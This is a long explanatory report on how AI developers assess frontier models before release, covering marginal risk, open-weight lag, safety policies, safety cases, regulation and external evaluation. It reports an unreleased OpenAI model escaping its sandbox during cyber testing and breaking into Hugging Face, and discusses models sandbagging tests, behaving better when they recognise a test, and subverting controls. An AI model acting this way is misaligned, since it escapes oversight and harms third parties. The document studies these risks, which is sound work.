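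When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research, they found that it explained why the marginal risk was low in some cases. For other threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, the research wasn't good enough to determine the marginal risk. They also found that disagreements often arose because studies covered different steps and made different assumptions. Models have changed a great deal since 2024, but evidence is still scarce. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline.

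How much a release changes also depends on what it is compared with. An open-weight model that can write exploits adds a lot to the software available in 2020. If a closed model is equally skilled, the open one adds no new ability, but it removes the filters and the risk of a ban. A fair comparison uses what criminals can actually get. If filters and bans keep nine in ten of them from using the closed model, an assessor can't treat its abilities as already available to all of them.

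A comparison made on the day of release can also go out of date, for example when others train the model further. The 2026 framework therefore suggests that developers decide beforehand what would trigger a new assessment.

### A baseline that keeps rising

When many developers judge their releases by marginal risk, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose that clinics suffer 50 serious attacks a year and that each new open-weight model raises the number by 10%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model makes only a small difference compared with what is already available. But after ten releases, clinics suffer about 130 attacks a year, without anyone having decided that 130 was acceptable.

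Defenders of the method can reply that it is still the right way to assess each decision. If the tenth developer withholds its model, the other nine models remain available, and there will be about 118 attacks instead of 130. The developer can prevent only those 12 attacks. Reducing the total further is a job for someone who can influence all ten developers, such as a government. The total can also fall between releases if clinics improve their defences.

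This reply is right about the tenth developer's choice, as long as its release doesn't influence the other developers. But a release can push rivals to publish sooner, and any attacks that result from their haste are part of the risk it adds. A comparison with existing models leaves those attacks out. It also gives nobody a reason to track the total risk. A simple remedy would be to publish two estimates, one relative to the models available today and the other relative to those available on a fixed date, say January 2024. The second estimate would show whether a series of small increases had added up to a risk that people would have rejected if it had come all at once.

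### How long does holding back help?

Holding a model back gives defenders time only until others publish an equally capable one. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a rough estimate of that time.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index of general ability. For each open-weight model, it uses the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

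Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, or eight points on its capabilities index. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to public benchmarks, which would make those benchmarks understate the lag.

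In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The leading open-weight model was then GLM-5.3, which Axios reported in August had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. A single benchmark can overstate a model's ability, and Epoch AI's estimate combines many. AISI's own tests put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and AISI says the gap has broadly held since then.

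The risk can change even if the lag stays the same. Closed models made some of their largest advances in hacking in the spring of 2026, and with the same lag as before, those abilities reached downloadable models in the autumn. The lag is also measured from the closed model's release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The time between a company first having an ability and everyone having it can therefore be longer than any of these figures.

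Lambert has questioned how much the delay achieved. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an earlier essay in which Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. Lambert expected more attacks, but saw this as "an acceleration" more than a new kind of danger. The main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its weights came out. A wave of serious flaws and hacks followed in October. Lambert still largely stands by the argument, but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software.

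The quiet month after the release of GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about what a release in April would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, software companies had spent several months repairing flaws that Mythos Preview and other closed models had found, so a quiet month is what we would expect if the delay worked. Lambert's stronger argument is that an exploit is only one step in an attack, because the attacker also has to, for example, get victims to the right web page.

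### How much of a head start do defenders need?

Some companies give defenders a new model before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when this strategy helps and how long the head start should last.

Their game has three players: a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first, either releasing its new model to both sides at once, giving it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withholding it from both. The defender and attacker then race over a few software flaws for up to 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each week, each side can try one step on one flaw, and a better model raises its chance of success.

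Once an exploit works, the attacker can use it every week, and the damage is proportional to the share of computers without the patch. A better model doesn't get patches installed faster. Landolt and colleagues used an industry average of about 63 days to repair a flaw, and assumed a patch reaches about 11% of computers each week until all of them have it.

The lab wants to maximise

U = u − c × w,

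where u is the defender's welfare (a negative number made up of the damage and the cost of the defender's work), w is the number of weeks the attacker has to wait for the new model, and c is what each week of waiting costs the lab.

A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues use weekly probabilities of 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch and test it, which takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 weeks, plus a week to ship the patch, or about 10.2 weeks in total. The table below shows the same calculation for other cases. It covers a single flaw and ignores the attacker's option of working backwards from a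 patch.

| Who has which model | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving both sides the better model speeds both up but widens the attacker's lead from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender has it, the patch comes first on average.

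The full game gives a similar result for the five models that Landolt and colleagues compared. When both sides switched from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale, and the defender's welfare hardly changed, from −13.8 to −13.2. One unit of welfare is the damage from a week's attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had an older model, welfare rose to −9.5 and attack frequency fell to 0.26. The gap between the two sides' models mattered much more than how good their shared model was. Releasing a model to both sides or withholding it from both creates no gap, so neither gives the defender this protection.

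For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the lab's best choice was a head start of 24 weeks if there were two flaws. With one flaw, the median was 12 weeks. Because the result doubles when a second flaw is added, no one should use it to set a schedule. Landolt and colleagues say that their model identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

The success probabilities are estimates that Landolt and colleagues got from GPT-5.1, not measurements. They had the model play five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and judge the probabilities from benchmark results. When they varied the estimates according to how much the five had disagreed, some head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulations. This is reassuring about the disagreements, but the test doesn't cover mistakes that all five shared, which are likely when one model plays every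 expert. The estimates matter a good deal, because having fewer steps doesn't guarantee the attacker a lead. With GPT-4o on both sides, the simple sum above has the defender finishing first, in about 35 weeks against the attacker's 39.

Landolt and colleagues also chose the cost of delay, 0.05 units a week, from a range in which the best answer is neither an immediate release nor the longest possible wait. Other simplifications affect the result in different directions. In the model, each side can see exactly how far the other has got, which helps the defender more than real life would. The attacker cares only about doing damage, not about costs, which overstates the harm. All defenders act as one player, whereas a real programme reaches the organisations the lab has picked, and a small clinic benefits only when its suppliers send it a patch.

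The model's most important omission is probably competition between labs. In the model, attackers stay a generation behind for as long as the lab chooses. A head start of 24 weeks (168 days) is shorter than the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI gives for cybersecurity, but longer than the 93 days that Raschka gives for general ability. If attackers can download an equally good model after 13 weeks, the remaining 11 weeks still cost the lab money but protect hardly anyone.

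Using a patch to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes has also become cheap. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 on security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users in an update. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. If defenders use early access to a model to write hundreds of patches, those patches can therefore also help attackers find the flaws. A lab that gives defenders early access would do better to time the wider release by how many computers have installed the patches, rather than by how many patches its partners have written.

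## How does an assessment become a release decision?

A developer that finds its new model breaks into simulated company networks in 9% of attempts still has to decide whether to release it. The largest developers have written policies for using test results to make this decision. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them.

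### From threat model to sign-off

Most of these policies follow roughly the same six steps. The table follows an invented company, Harrow, through them with its model H-2.

| Step | What the company has to settle | What Harrow does |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could cause which harm, and how | It considers a small group with ordinary programming skills that breaks into a water company's office network, crosses to the computers that run the pumps, and cuts off a city's water |
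| Capability threshold | How able a model must be to make this a serious worry | It sets the line at making the crossing in 20% of attempts on realistic replica networks |
| Evaluation | Whether the model is that able | It runs 200 attempts, and H-2 succeeds in 18 (9%) |
| Safeguards | What would stop people from using the ability for harm | It trains H-2 to refuse, filters requests, closes suspicious accounts and checks the identity of security professionals |
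| Remaining risk | How much harm is still likely | It estimates 0.084 extra attacks a year, against a limit of 0.1 |
| Sign-off | Who accepts that risk | Its chief executive decides, on the safety team's advice |

H-2 scored less than half the threshold, but it reached the 5% alert level that Harrow had set in case its testers missed something. Harrow therefore treats H-2 as if it had reached the threshold.

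The evaluation also influences which safeguards Harrow needs. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the research institute GovAI, describes testing before release as a way to set the conditions of release and design the safeguards. If H-2 had failed at everything except finding the first way in, Harrow might have needed only a filter for that task.

To estimate the remaining risk, Harrow assumes that 40 groups a year will try such an attack. Each has a 0.5% chance of success without the model and would have a 4% chance with its unrestricted help, so a release without safeguards would add 40 × 3.5%, or 1.4 attacks a year. Harrow then pays testers to play 50 such groups. Three of them get the help they want despite the safeguards. If 6% of real groups also got that help, the release would add 1.4 × 0.06, or 0.084 attacks a year, which is about one every 12 years.

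This is below Harrow's limit, but the estimate rests on few trials. With three breaches in 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 17%, or 0.02 to 0.23 extra attacks a year. Harrow could narrow the interval by running more trials. If there were only six breaches in 200 trials, the upper end would be about 6.4%, or 0.09 attacks a year, just under the limit. But testing the safeguards doesn't measure how many groups will try. If 80 groups tried instead of 40, the original estimate would double to 0.17 attacks a year, and H-2 would fail.

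So whoever signs off has to make a judgement. The chief executive could approve the release, refuse it, or choose something in between, such as giving everyone H-2 as a chatbot but letting only vetted security firms use the version that runs commands for hours at a time.

### OpenAI's levels and their rewrite

OpenAI's policy, set out in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, is close to this chain. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

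In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
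- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI doesn't release a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Words such as "many" and "sufficiently" leave a lot to these people's judgment. For example, they would have to decide whether a model that can exploit flaws in six well-protected systems can do so in "many."

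In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. It had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in showed that a model can cause harm before there is a release to decide on. OpenAI had been testing its models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards when they escaped from their isolated environment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The choice of safeguards depends on estimated capability, so the underestimate also weakened the safeguards.

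According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately began monitoring all reinforcement learning and all tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activities it covers.

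OpenAI still used the existing thresholds in September when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at Critical. It has since published parts of its new approach separately. On 28 September it published guidelines on safety cases, while it was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, organises the safeguards by stage: sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

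### Google DeepMind's alerts and Anthropic's Risk Reports

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets levels for misuse, including harmful manipulation, and for automating AI research. Its approach to models that might undermine human control is exploratory. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert set below each level, like Harrow's alarm at 5%. If a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case before any external launch. For the levels on automating research, it also does this before large internal deployments.

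Anthropic used to have the strictest rules of the three. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a specified set of safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place, it had to hold back the model or pause training. Such a rule works well if tests give a clear yes or no, but test results were increasingly unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't established that it did.

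Version 3, from February 2026, switched to relying mostly on overall judgements, though it kept some thresholds, such as one for a model that lets AI research make two years of progress in one. Anthropic now regularly publishes Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models, its safeguards and how much risk it thinks remains. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must publish an explanation of how the new model changes the analysis. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the risk of someone producing known chemical or biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It judged the risk from novel weapons to be low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released the model to everyone, and the risk from misaligned models to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

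A judgement like this uses more of the evidence. With only a yes-or-no threshold of 20%, results of 19% and 1% would count the same, while 19% and 21% would lead to different decisions. A Risk Report can explain that 19% is worrying because the score was still rising when the tests ended. However, outsiders can easily check whether a company obeyed a numerical rule, but can hardly check whether "very low" was right. Anthropic can also change what the judgement has to cover. It lists version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, as current, so it has revised the policy four times since February.

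| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the decision turns on | An overall judgement of risk, with a few thresholds | High and Critical levels in three fields | Critical capability levels, with earlier alerts |
| What a much stronger model needs before release | A published account of how it changes the latest Risk Report | Safeguards that minimise the risk enough, once it is High | A reviewed safety case, once it reaches a level |
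| Who decides inside the company | Its leadership and Responsible Scaling Officer | Its leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

Version 3 also dropped Anthropic's commitments to pause on its own. The company argued that one developer could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone, and that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is serious because a pause at Anthropic would not reduce the risk from a rival's model, and Anthropic might lose whatever influence it has over the industry.

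But a promise to pause matters most when keeping it would hurt the company, and rivals will nearly always be close enough for a pause to hurt. The argument would therefore excuse almost any company from almost any pause. A short pause also does less harm to the company than the argument implies. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in 2026, kept its largest run on hold for longer, and still released Astra in early September. This shows only that a leading company can withstand a pause of a few weeks, and a pause of a year might well have the effects Anthropic fears.

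### Safety cases

Harrow's table lists what the company did but doesn't show why those steps make the release safe enough. A safety case is meant to show this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI builds its safety cases from safety claims. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and it should specify the risks and conditions it covers. The whole case must also include its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk.

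The simplest safety case is an argument from inability, which holds that the model can't cause a particular harm because it can't do something the harm requires. Suppose Harrow's previous model, H-1, had failed all 200 attempts to cross to the control network.

| Part | Harrow's case for H-1 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing H-1 won't noticeably raise the chance that a group with ordinary skills cuts off a city's water |
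| Argument | The group must cross from the office network to the control network. H-1 can't do this or help anyone else do it, so the group gets no further than it would without H-1 |
| Evidence | H-1 failed 200 times out of 200, so its success rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Testers used a version without refusals and spent more on each attempt than such a group could. In a trial, people with H-1 did no better than people without it |
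| Assumptions | The replicas resemble real networks, H-1 didn't fail on purpose, and nobody will greatly improve it after release |

If the assumptions hold, Harrow needs no safeguards against this attack, because H-1 couldn't make the crossing even if Harrow's filter broke or someone stole the parameters.

H-2's 18 successes refute the second step of the argument, and further failures in testing wouldn't change that. Harrow could make the weaker claim that H-2 usually fails, but a low success rate gives little protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 9% chance of success, has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once.

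In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen distinguish four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. The first is inability, the argument that the system is not capable of causing a catastrophe. They expect developers to need the other three as models become more powerful.

In an argument from control, the developer claims that measures around the model will prevent the harm even though the model has the ability to cause it. For H-2, Harrow would have to show that attackers seldom get past the refusals and filters, and that it would notice those who do and cut them off before they finished the attack. Harrow has evidence for the first part from the 50 groups that its testers played. For the second, it would need to measure how long its staff take to detect and close an attacker's account. It would also need evidence that nobody can steal H-2, which was a minor matter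 in the case for H-1, because a thief could run H-2 without any of these measures.

A model might also cause harm without a malicious user, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Control then means a sandbox and monitoring that would stop the model even if it tried to get out. An argument from trustworthiness claims that the model wouldn't try. The evidence for this concerns the model's propensities, such as how it behaves when a test gives it an easy chance to break a rule. Trustworthiness is harder to establish than inability, since a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would elsewhere. The fourth kind of argument defers to credible AI advisers, but a developer first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy, so this mostly moves the problem to another model.

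The developer of an open-weight model can hardly argue that safeguards will prevent misuse, since users can remove them. The developer still has to argue mainly that the model lacks dangerous abilities, or else that society can withstand the misuse. As open-weight models gain dangerous abilities, their developers have fewer good arguments than companies that keep their models on their own computers.

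### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI extended safety cases from release to training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The paper treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexities that make it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation.

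The Chinese financial journalist 卜 describes the guidelines in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The case has to cover three layers: training that makes misbehaviour less likely, sandboxes that contain it, and monitoring that catches it. A colleague outside the team that wrote the case then looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new security flaw undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

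The dissent report is a good idea, because people who have spent months on a model aren't likely to look hard for reasons not to release it. The vetoes probably add less than they seem to. The three reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so they will tend to overlook the same things. If each had an independent 50% chance of overlooking a fatal flaw, all three would overlook it only 12.5% of the time, but shared blind spots would make that chance higher.

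Safety cases may also not suit general-purpose models at all. Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance, explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) that engineers begin by defining the system's boundary, then usually argue that the system is safe within its operating domain and when used as intended. A general-purpose model has no such domain, and many of the worst risks come from deliberate misuse. Long argues that applying the method to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions about how such agents work.

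Writing a safety case can at least make a developer state which answers to those questions it is assuming, though the case can't settle them. A critic of Harrow can then dispute the figure of 40 groups directly instead of arguing about whether H-2 is "safe".

### What does the law require?

The EU has the most detailed rules. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Unless the developer can show that the model is an exception, it must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

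The Act doesn't spell out how to do this, but a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 does, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The Code's safety chapter includes nearly all the steps that Harrow followed. A signatory has to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It must decide in advance what level of each risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if the model stays below that level by a safety margin. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally before the release, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators.

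Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. But the Commission can demand information, run its own tests on the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessment and outside evaluators' role in it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent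 danger to life. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and doesn't let the state block a release, but it does let the state penalise a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. So a voluntary promise becomes partly binding once a company publishes it. Unfortunately, this means a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. Harrow would be less likely to be penalised if it promised to "carefully consider" the risk to water companies than if it promised to stay below 0.1 attacks a year.

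The United States had no comparable federal law as of 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much a developer would have to do before releasing a model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

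Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and will back state laws until Congress acts.

### Can developers judge their own models?

Outside the EU, the developer mostly decides which harms to look for, how much risk to accept and whether its own tests are good enough. It also gets the revenue from a release, while other people suffer most of the harm. If cutting off a city's water does $200 million of damage, then at Harrow's estimate of 0.084 attacks a year, the expected damage is about $17 million a year, nearly all of it to people who had no say in the decision.

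The choice of harms matters a good deal. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks and left it mainly to its rules on use. A few months later, harmful manipulation was one of the four risks in the EU's Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document from May 2026 that explains how the company meets its legal duties, covers it. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, which defines OpenAI's own approach, this one has to follow the law's list. (Even a regulator's list leaves out harms that nobody has thought of.)

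Developers sometimes reach conclusions that hurt them. Anthropic has disclosed errors in its own testing, and OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical and delayed parts of its release. Such cases are good evidence that self-assessment isn't just advertising, but they don't show how often developers interpret unclear results in their own favor, because outsiders rarely hear about it when they do.

An outside assessor can look for them if the developer allows it. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual guardrails. But METR (2026) notes that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report's text. OpenAI could therefore influence what the public learned about the test.

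After the Hugging Face incident, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether its models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

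Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms unusually clearly. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI approves who takes part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce may say publicly if the removals affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete version. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

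Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) make the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

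Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but finds that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. The assessors will see training records and internal tests that outsiders have rarely seen, and most can disclose at least some of the limits on their work. The public will learn, for instance, if OpenAI refuses a request from Transluce. But employees often know which tests their colleagues distrust, and the restrictions on conversations make that kind of knowledge the hardest to get.

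None of the four can stop a release, but they can complain to OpenAI's executives or board, or publish what they found. Some critics look to public officials for a stronger check. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, argues that company employees made the safety decisions at each step of the Hugging Face incident, even though state attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about such decisions.

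Government testers have the most independence from the developer, but in Britain and the United States they still work by agreement with it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two countries' AI testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, with concrete improvements to its systems. A regulator that had to approve each release could refuse one that the developer wanted, but it would face the same uncertain evidence. An official reading Harrow's safety case would have to decide whether three breaches in 50 trials and a guess about 40 groups of criminals were good enough. Unlike Harrow's chief executive, the official would have no share in the profits and would answer to the people whose water was at risk.

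## What did actual release decisions rest on?

Harrow is invented, but AI developers have explained some of their real decisions in enough detail to compare them. For each case, we can ask what the developer assessed, what it found, who got the model, and what people learned afterwards. Most of the answers come from the developers themselves. A company that released a model after a careless assessment would have had little reason to write about it, so these cases probably look more careful than the average release.

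### GPT-2: caution without a threshold

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published only a version less than a tenth of that size. Its researchers had seen how convincing the model's samples were, and they worried about fake news, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI had not set a capability threshold or tested what criminals could do with the model. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wasn't sure it was right.

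Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied what people could do with GPT-2, and OpenAI summarised their results in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release*. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts out of 10. The version with 774 million parameters scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last step of the release added little to the credibility of the texts people could already generate. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

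OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but warned that this wasn't accurate enough to use on its own. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 1% of the posts on a forum, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the posts that people wrote. People would then have written about five out of six of the flagged posts.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own replica of the full model in August, so the delay hadn't stopped people who really wanted a model like it from getting one. The staged release seems to have produced more knowledge than protection. That knowledge is now mostly of historical interest, because current models write far better.

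### Claude Opus 4: a threshold that Anthropic couldn't rule out

By May 2025, Anthropic had a written threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial for Claude Opus 4, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. After results like this, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

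Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public under its stricter safeguards, which included filters for a narrow set of weapons-related requests and better protection against theft of the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards. The filters would affect few customers, so Anthropic could apply the stricter safeguards before it had proof that the model needed them.

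When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it was no longer certain that its narrow filter was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and it was worried that well-resourced groups might use a model for dangerous research.

### Two open models

A developer can't add a filter to weights that people have already downloaded, so OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that Sam Altman postponed the release for the second time in four weeks for more safety tests in high-risk areas, in the same week that Moonshot introduced its open-weight Kimi K2.

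*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published by OpenAI in August 2025, describes the most important test. OpenAI fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. The fine-tuned model still fell short of OpenAI's High threshold in both fields and did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had also rated below High. It was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models but did not substantially advance what was available.

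This is a much better test for open-weight models than checking whether they refuse harmful requests, though it covers only the methods and budget that OpenAI's researchers had in 2025. Other companies have since published much stronger open-weight models, so whatever gpt-oss added in 2025 would hardly help an attacker today.

Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, comes from public institutions. The Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre lead the project. In its technical report, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team ran automated tests of safety, excessive refusal and hallucination. Before the release, it also checked nine areas by hand:

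- weapons of mass destruction, including explosives
- dual use and insurgency
- information operations
- sexual abuse, including of children
- offensive cybersecurity
- prompt injection through images or sound
- harmful disinformation
- harmful health advice
- defamation of private people

The list is broader than the three fields in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It also includes instructions hidden in pictures, which weren't a risk for Apertus 1.0 because it handled only text.

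The team published the weights under a permissive licence, together with the training code, the data and intermediate versions of the models. Some of those versions predate the later safety training, so someone who wants a model without that training can download one instead of having to remove it. The download page records that each user accepts the rules on acceptable use, and lets the team send updates to those who run the model. The team can therefore warn them about a problem it discovers later, but can't make them act on the warning.

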